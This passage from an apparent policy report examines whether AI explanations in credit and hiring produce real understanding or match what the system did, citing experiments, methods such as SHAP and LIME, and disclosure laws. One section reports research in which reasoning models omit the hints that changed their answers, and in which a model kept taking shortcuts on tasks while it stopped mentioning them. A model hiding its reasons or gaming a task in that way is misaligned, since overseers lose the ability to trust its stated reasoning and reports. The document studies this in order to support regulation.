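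*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a women's organisation could challenge the lender's refusal rates without first finding a woman whose own refusal was clearly wrong. It could also raise objections that the reviewer of a single loan has no authority to settle, for instance that the lender should not use a certain kind of data at all. But to prove that the lender refuses women at a higher rate than men, the organisation would need the lender's figures for both sexes, which individual refusal notices do not include.

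## Whether explanations produce understanding or only the feeling of it

A loan applicant who is told why she was refused may feel that she understands the lender's model but still be unable to predict how it would treat a slightly different application. This matters to the false-belief argument because people who wrongly think they understand a system have less reason to question it. Researchers have tested this part of the argument more directly than any other.

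### How experiments measure understanding

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand a system. Researchers usually measure it by asking them to rate a statement such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. To measure actual understanding, researchers ask people to predict what the system will do with a new case, or show them a case the system gets wrong and check whether they correct it. Many experiments also measure trust, through another rating, or reliance, which is how often people follow the system's advice. High reliance isn't evidence of understanding, since someone can follow good advice without knowing how the system produced it.

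Explanations can improve people's understanding and also make them overestimate it more. Suppose people who see only a model's decisions predict three of ten new decisions correctly and think they got four. People who also see explanations predict five correctly and think they got eight. The second group predicts better, but overestimates its score by three instead of one. To detect this, an experiment needs both a test and a self-rating, from people with explanations and from people without them. Most experiments on this question lack at least one of these parts.

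### Lenders who thought they understood the model

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices, and lower their ratings once they have to explain how the devices work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model.

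The participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a risk of default that a working model had predicted from seven facts about the loan and the borrower. The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that assigns each fact a share of the difference between the borrower's predicted risk and the average. The average risk was 32 per cent, and for one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. Red shading marked facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue marked facts that lowered it. Participants could also invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

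Forty people took part with a researcher present by video, and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | 40 people with a researcher | 107 people online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
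| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. The group supervised by a researcher got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so both had learned something, but not much. Taking the test did not lower participants' ratings of their own understanding, but seeing their scores did. In the supervised group, ratings also fell when participants had to write out their understanding. An applicant who reads a refusal letter normally isn't given a score or required to write out what they understood.

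The explanations were probably not the only cause of the overconfidence. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42 points. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much of the overconfidence the explanations caused, or whether people would have scored worse without them.

Some of the participants' mistakes would also be easy to make with a refusal letter. The shading showed each fact's effect for one borrower, but that effect depended on the borrower's other facts. Some participants remembered a simple rule, such as that self-employed borrowers in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered.

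### Explanations that raise ratings

People sometimes respond to a reason that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, a stranger asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the stranger had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 93 per cent agreed when the stranger added "because I have to make copies". When the stranger had 20 pages, adding that reason made no difference.

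In 2019, Malin Eiband and three co-authors tested the idea in a laboratory study of 30 people, using software that recommends food. Explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones, but with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The photocopier result also suggests that people examine a reason more carefully when accepting it would burden them, and a refused mortgage is a far greater burden than waiting for someone to copy 20 pages.

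In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations would reveal a defect in an AI system. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in a sentence. For half of the items, they secretly gave the system a grey version of the picture, while participants saw it in colour. They used only pictures where losing the colour had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. All of them rated, from 1 to 5, how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was.

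The researchers expected the explanations to expose the missing colours, but the average rating for recognising colours in the grey pictures rose from about 1.7 without explanations to 2.2 with them, and every other rating rose too. This was partly because the explanations were false. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had received no colours.

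A rating of 2.2 is still low, because people could see for themselves that the answers were wrong. A refused loan applicant can't check the decision this way, because nobody can see whether she would have repaid. The effect on her could be larger, though this experiment doesn't measure it.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied explanations of technical charts written by a language model. Each of 128 people saw seven charts, on topics such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, once with the explanation and once without it. The explanations raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model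 gave similar results.

However, the experiment did not measure actual understanding, and Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created only an illusion of it. They also instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where it could, so besides explaining the chart, the text about circuit boards described how much such charts had helped factory inspectors. That could raise a reader's trust even if they still couldn't read the chart, and the circuit boards produced the largest gain in perceived understanding. People spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or they may have skimmed it.

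These ratings still show a risk in enforcing disclosure rules. If a business checked its compliance with California's right of access by asking customers whether they felt informed, it could pass even if the text it gave them had taught them nothing.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested actual understanding in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether people saw its formula or only its predictions. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from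 how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better than everyone else at predicting the model's output. This is real understanding, which counts against any claim that disclosure produces only the feeling of it. But seeing the formula did not help them catch the model's worst mistake. The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it didn't account for that unusual combination. Everyone's estimates were too high, but people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's wrong price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, gave the same result.

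People's stated confidence was also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. A rise in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people will defer to a system.

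Explanations did change how far people deferred to an AI in the experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that mattered in a review or gave reasons for an answer to a logic question.

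On all three tasks, people advised by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explaining the advice did not significantly improve performance over simply stating how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations can weaken a safeguard without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a lender's model gives good advice on 80 applications and bad advice on 20. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 70 of the good recommendations and 10 of the bad ones. With explanations, she follows 74 and 14. She makes 80 right decisions either way, but with explanations she catches 6 of the model's mistakes instead of 10, which is a problem if the law relies on her to catch them.

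### When people do learn what a system will do

The most encouraging results come from Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants first looked at a ranked feed, then practised guessing which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, learning after each guess whether they were right. They then took a final test of the same kind without feedback.

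The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its central idea comes readily to mind, compact if people can grasp it as one idea, and aligned if people apply the idea as the algorithm does. Participants were right 85 per cent of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent for the others, where guessing would give 50. Even the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions reached 79.6 per cent, while the easiest of the others reached 61.6.

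Computational complexity mattered much less. Participants did well with a deep learning model that ranked posts by toxicity, because they had a similar idea of what was toxic. They did badly with an algorithm that only counted words such as "I" and "my", because they did not think of that rule. Disclosure could easily fix the second failure, since a single sentence would tell people what the algorithm counts. Participants who fully worked out an algorithm's rule correctly predicted 97.5 per cent of its choices.

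A credit model is harder to understand, because no familiar idea captures how it weights its variables. In the experiment, an algorithm that took a post's likes, subtracted 20 times its retweets and divided by its views failed on compactness, although it used only three numbers. Applicants also get far less practice than these participants did, and someone who applies for two loans in five years can't learn a lender's model from feedback.

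Direct explanations can also improve actual understanding. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues had 199 people study an algorithm for university admissions. People understood the algorithm better when they could see its inner workings or use a tool to change an applicant's details. The tool helped more but took longer. Trust in the algorithm did not vary with the explanation people received or how well they understood it, so at least in this case people learned without becoming more deferential.

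More detail can reduce trust. In 2016, René Kizilcec reported an experiment in an online course where students marked each other's work and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. When the explanation also included the raw marks and each adjustment, their trust fell again. These students resemble refused applicants more closely than most participants in such research do, because an algorithm had made a decision about them and they had reason to be disappointed.

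### Conditions that separate the results

The amount of information people must handle at once helps explain why some disclosures improve understanding and others don't. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, behind even those who saw no formula. A lender could therefore leave applicants with less understanding by publishing a formula with 100 variables than by giving them a few worked examples.

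People with a visible formula seem to have missed the overpriced apartment because the formula distracted them rather than convinced them. In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people for their own estimates before showing them the model, and those who saw a formula then corrected the mistake as well as the others did. In a fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake if they had no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. A lender could use both remedies by having loan officers record their own view before they see the score and by flagging unusual applications.

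An explanation's effect also depends on whether it includes evidence against the system's answer. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues had three groups of 50 people judge 50 beer reviews each. Highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer increased reliance on wrong advice. The increase was smaller when the AI also highlighted the words that counted against its answer. In the main study, highlighting the opposing words only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve people's decisions. Refusal letters usually give only the reasons against an applicant. A reviewer who sees only those reasons may be slower to notice a strong repayment record.

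Studies that report better decisions with explanations should also be checked for how accurate the AI was compared with the people. If the AI was much more accurate, anything that persuaded people to follow it would have improved their results, even if they understood nothing about it. Bansal and colleagues found that the AI was much more accurate in most such studies. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

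### Applicants, staff and regulators

Most of these experiments used paid volunteers who lost nothing if the system was wrong. Someone refused a loan has a reason to look for flaws and may notice that the lender recorded facts about her wrongly. She might therefore be more sceptical than the volunteers, but she has no practice cases and nobody to tell her whether she has understood the decision correctly.

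The experiments leave a larger gap in the false-belief argument. Participants reported how well they understood a system, how competent they thought it was or how much they trusted it. No experiment measured whether they thought the organisation's staff understood the system or could control it, or whether those who felt reassured went on to make fewer complaints.

The results apply more directly to staff, because many participants played the role of someone who makes decisions using a system's advice. Training in AI does not seem to protect against overconfidence. Chromik and colleagues cite research in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find faults. Truss and colleagues describe a study in which people with and without a background in AI had unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers.

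Knowledge of the task itself can help much more. Factory inspectors who saw a coloured map of the areas an AI had flagged as suspicious on a circuit board detected 93 per cent of defects, compared with 82 per cent without the map, and worked just as fast. They could look at the highlighted area and see whether a part was missing. A loan officer who reads that short employment raised an applicant's risk can check the employment dates, but not whether the applicant will repay. Explanations are therefore likely to help most where staff can check the system's claim against something else.

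None of these experiments tested regulators, who, unlike the participants, can run a model on thousands of cases instead of relying on an impression from a few. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the same formula that distracted their participants to find where the model would fail. They could see how much it added for each bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Laypeople's difficulties are therefore a poor argument against giving regulators access to a model.

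Regulators could also use these methods to check lenders' refusal letters. A lender could show its standard letter to 100 people and ask which of three changes would have led to approval. If 90 said they understood the letter but only 35 chose the right change, hardly more than would by guessing, the regulator could require the lender to rewrite it.

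## Whether explanations match what the system did

A refusal letter that every applicant understands can still give the wrong reason. A lender usually can't determine the reasons directly from a complex model, so it uses separate software to estimate which facts counted most, and lists the top few in the letter. American law requires the reasons to be accurate. But according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the law prescribes no single method for choosing them, and a lender doesn't have to say how or why a fact counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore follow an accepted method in good faith and still leave out the fact that mattered most.

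The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders about software that explains a model's decisions after the fact in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It noted that these explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but lenders are still legally required to give accurate reasons.

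### How the software finds a reason

One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME reports the facts with the largest weights in the formula as the reasons for the decision. It alters the copies at random, so a second run on the same application can put the reasons in a different order. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as those of SHAP, the main alternative.

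SHAP uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between two scores among the facts that produced it. Suppose a lender refuses any applicant whose refusal score from its model is above 60. A woman with a low income and large debts scores 80. SHAP compares her with an approved applicant who earns far more, owes little and scores 20.

The software then swaps her facts into his record. With her income and his debts, the score is 50. With his income and her debts, it is 30. Her income adds 30 points if swapped first (from 20 to 50) and 50 points if swapped second (from 30 to 80), an average of 40. Her debts add 10 points if swapped first and 30 if swapped second, an average of 20. Together they account for the whole gap of 60 points, and the letter gives low income as the main reason.

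Now suppose the software compares her with a different approved applicant, who has the same small debts but earns only slightly more than she does.

| Record | Score, compared with the high earner | Score, compared with the modest earner |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant's income and debts | 20 | 40 |
| Her income, approved applicant's debts | 50 | 50 |
| Approved applicant's income, her debts | 30 | 70 |
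| Her income and debts | 80 | 80 |
| **Points for income** | 40 | 10 |
| **Points for debts** | 20 | 30 |

The main reason is now her debts, although the model, her application and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she scored worse than a high earner, and the second why she scored worse than someone much like her. But the first letter would lead her to look for a better-paid job, and the second to pay off her credit card.

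### Which applicant to compare with

The official interpretation of the American rule gives two examples of acceptable comparisons, one with applicants who only just passed and one with all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* favours a comparison close to the pass mark, because the letter should show an applicant where she fell short of approval. The paper examines a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that allows this comparison, although their own illustration used a profile more favourable than one near the pass mark.

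Even when refused applicants are compared only with people who just passed, the main reason given for a refusal can depend on which of those people are chosen. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a lender and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, and then with those who had only just passed and whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The main reason differed between the two comparisons for 32 per cent of the refused applicants.

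In the most extreme case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. Missed payments were the main reason when the applicant was compared with the broad sample, because only about half of that sample had missed any. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit on average, so heavy borrowing became the main reason in that comparison. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov knew every applicant's true risk. When they explained the true risk instead of the model's estimate, the main reason changed for only about 7 per cent of applicants, so the model's mistakes mattered much less than the choice of comparison.

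Shapley values can also hide the fact that an applicant most needs to check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which a short credit history and a high card balance add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each fact, so a letter that gives the top two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the card balance alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed fact. If the balance is a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

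### How often methods give different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another.

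Krishna and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on several models. One was a neural network trained on only seven facts about each American defendant. For at least some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders. The methods generally agreed less on German credit data, which has 20 facts per applicant, and even less on news articles. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which parts of a photograph mattered.

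In lending, explanation methods tend to agree on which factors matter but not on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important factors for a credit-risk model, but LIME's top factor, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that they shared only six on the German credit data. These rankings cover a model's decisions overall, not its decision about one applicant. Still, an American refusal notice gives at most about four reasons, so the order affects which reasons are included.

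Some of the conflict may arise because two methods measure different things, such as by comparing an applicant with different people, or because one of them used too few samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends ruling out such causes before concluding that two methods really disagree. It also cites a proof that no method of this kind can have every property on a short list that people would intuitively want. A legislature therefore can't solve the problem by prescribing a single correct method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial data and real records, found that none was best in every setting, and recommends choosing by measured fidelity instead of reputation.

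When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to practitioners who use explanation methods, in 86 per cent of answers the practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they did not know how to choose.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they describe the system accurately, because two methods can be wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement as something a developer can set while training a model. Research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown that a dishonest deployer can manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias.

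Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 76.8 per cent of the comparisons, the two models had at least one different factor in their top three, and in 8 per cent they had none in common. Most of this disagreement reflected real differences in how the models worked. Two lenders can therefore refuse the same woman and give her different reasons that are both accurate. An audit might also find sex among the top factors in one lender's model and not in another's, even though they made the same decisions.

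### Language models that give their own reasons

A deployer can also have a language model assess an application and write the reasons itself, without separate software to explain the decision. The model generates these reasons the same way it generates any other text, which doesn't guarantee that they describe what determined the decision. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than reasons written afterwards because it can influence the answer, but it may still omit something important.

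Researchers can measure such omissions by changing one thing in a question and checking whether the model mentions it when its answer changes. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both and may have different rates, but the test would work just as well on a model that assesses loans.

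Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

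Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety report's finding that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same run, so the model had not simply become more honest in its work. The report also found that in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had made it stop mentioning them in the first run.

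This was one small run, and the tasks weren't decisions about people. But it suggests that regulators could be misled if they judge a system by the wording of its reasons. If a lender's model stops mentioning applicants' postcodes, it may still be using them.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that deployers should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read directly. She reasons that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would do everything the model does, and the deployer could use the explanation instead. An explanation that is right nine times in ten is still wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

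Her best-known example is a set of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. They were about as accurate as the secret COMPAS model, which can draw on more than 100 facts about a person. Defendants can check the rules against their own records in a few seconds. They can also see that the rules treat men differently from women, and can object to that.

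Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data like these, where each column of a table has a clear meaning, such as age or income. She argues that complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data once somebody has prepared the data well. For a home-equity loan competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, she and her colleagues built a readable model that predicted missed payments about as well as opaque models did. This is good evidence that a lender might lose little accuracy by switching to a readable model, but it doesn't prove this for every lender, since a large bank may have far more data than the competition provided.

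Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models often predict better. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most people never try to build a readable alternative, and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. If so, an entire industry's use of opaque models is weak evidence that it needs them. A regulator could ask a lender to show that it had tried to build a readable model.

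The proposal is much harder to apply to photographs, speech or free text. Rudin describes image models that are easier to interpret, but no model that fits on an index card can assess a covering letter as well as a language model can. A deployer can sometimes avoid this problem by splitting the work. A language model could extract facts from an applicant's documents, such as her income and length of employment, and a readable model could then make the decision. The applicant could check the extracted facts against her payslips, and anyone could check the rules used to make the decision.

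A lender using a readable model also has to choose which reasons to put in a rejection letter. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points out of 60 for income and 10 out of 30 for payment history. She lost more points on income, but if people who only just passed typically scored 25 for income and 28 for payment history, she fell further behind them on payment history. The lender has to choose which comparison to use, but because the model is readable, it can give her the whole scorecard so that she can see both answers.

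### What a regulator could require as proof

A regulator that wants proof that explanations match what the system did first has to decide what an explanation means, because reasonable tests can conflict. Suppose a model adds the same 40 points to an applicant's risk score whether she has a recent default, large debts or both. This applicant has both, but her rejection letter lists only the default. If a test keeps the default and replaces her other facts with those of an approved applicant, her score stays high and the letter passes. The letter fails a test that replaces only the default, because her debts keep the score high.

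*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* concludes that an explanation's purpose should guide the choice of test. American refusal notices are partly meant to help people correct errors and qualify next time, so a sensible test would replace all the listed facts at once and see whether the model then approves the application. The letter about the default would fail this test, and a letter that also listed the debts would pass.

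The lender could run this test on 500 letters. The result would need a baseline, because many refused applicants are close to the cut-off and almost any improvement would get them through. If replacing the listed facts led to approval in 450 cases, and replacing the same number of other facts did so in 430, applicants would learn very little from the letters. If the second figure were 90, the lender would have a strong case that the letters matched what the system did. The lender would also have to change linked facts together because, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, no applicant could have a record with a new card balance but the old percentage of credit used.

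The regulator could ask for a few other things at little extra cost:

- the comparison group, the reason for choosing it, and the share of applicants whose main reason would change with another defensible group
- the results of running the explanation software several times on the same applications
- a trial of the software on a model whose rules the regulator already knows
- the version of the model and the data behind each decision, so that an auditor can repeat the tests

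Testing a language model's explanations would have to involve changing the facts of a case and seeing whether the decision changes, not judging how convincing the reasons sound. An auditor could first check how often decisions change when identical applications are resubmitted, then alter only the postcode in 1,000 applications. If the postcode changed 80 decisions but appeared in the stated reasons for 20 of them, the explanations for the other 60, or 75 per cent, would omit a decisive fact.

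Any fixed pass mark encourages lenders to do only enough to meet it. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that rules on explanation could turn into box-ticking, with legal thresholds replacing scientific standards. A regulator can reduce that risk by choosing some of the test cases itself and not announcing them in advance.

A regulator that requires accurate explanations has to decide what happens to a lender that can't validate them. In 2022, the CFPB said a lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Under that rule, a lender that couldn't validate its explanations would have to replace the model, even if the model predicted defaults well.

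## What happens when the law orders publication

Some laws make deployers publish information such as audit results or a description of how an agency uses its software. Anyone can read this information, whereas an explanation of a refusal goes to one applicant. Most people affected by the decisions will never look at it, but a journalist, researcher or regulator might, and could act for all of them.

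### The steps between publication and change

The policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain how mandatory disclosure is meant to work in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). An organisation publishes information, people notice it, understand it and change what they do, and the organisation responds. They examined 18 disclosure policies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites their finding that such disclosures are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, because the information is poor or organisations find loopholes.

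A law that orders employers to publish audits of their hiring software relies on five steps. The employer has to publish the audit, and an applicant has to find it, understand it and act on it, perhaps by applying elsewhere. The employer then has to change or drop the software. If each step works half the time, all five work about 3 per cent of the time.

One capable reader can improve those odds for everyone, but a duty to publish doesn't create such readers. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argued in *Transparent to Whom?* (2019) that there can be no algorithmic accountability without a "critical audience" of people who are able and willing to question what an organisation shows them.

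Even simple disclosures are hard to evaluate. In 1998 Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene, and a well-known study credited the grades with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two co-authors found the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across the region.

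*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which Ho also co-wrote, describes three fallacies in rules on AI training data. Lawmakers assume that they have required the right disclosures for their goal, that companies will make them accurately, and that the information will change what companies do or what the public understands. The paper calls the resulting shortfalls the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

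A law can require disclosure without requiring the information a person needs. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Even if the law were perfectly enforced, the summary would not tell a woman whether her own medical records are in the data. She would have to search the data itself. Outsiders also struggle to check the summary, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it.

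### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what these gaps look like in practice. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. It covers software that employers and employment agencies use to decide whom to hire or promote, and it imposes three main duties:

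- an audit every year by an independent auditor, comparing the software's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two
- a summary of the results on the employer's website
- a notice to candidates saying that the employer will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses

Candidates must get the notice ten business days before the employer uses the software, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the enforcing agency's page on the law. The notice must tell them how to ask for a different selection process. But the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because a candidate has a disability.

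The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses. The law sets no minimum for it, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8, and keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

Employers also largely decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if the software's score or ranking is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the score a weight of 60 per cent and the interview 40 per cent must publish an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights the two equally isn't covered. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether it is covered.

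### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

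The students found no audit for 95 per cent of employers, but some of these employers may not have broken the law. They may not use such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may have hidden the audit too well for the students to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether missing documents are a violation. When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

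The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. The main difficulty, though, is that nobody knows how many of the 391 employers should have published something.

Applicants would have had trouble finding the documents that did exist. The students often failed to find them within the time limit, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers put the information in a website footer and others under frequently asked questions. Fewer than a third of the documents that students took for audit reports were audit reports. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its software was not covered.

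An applicant who found an audit would usually have seen tables of rates and ratios with little explanation. None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help her decide whether to apply.

### Favourable results and missing applicants

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the early audits were below 0.8. That looked reassuring, but employers had good reason to publish only favourable results. A bad ratio could help someone sue them, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thought it had a 1 per cent chance of paying that maximum, its expected fine for a year of not publishing would be about $5,500.

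Some employers do seem to have made this choice. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the software in New York.

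For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made a much larger collection, spending hundreds of hours to find 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios concerned race, alone or combined with sex.

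Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the audit left them out of its calculations. Suppose software selects 400 of 800 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black and the software rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 300, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6.

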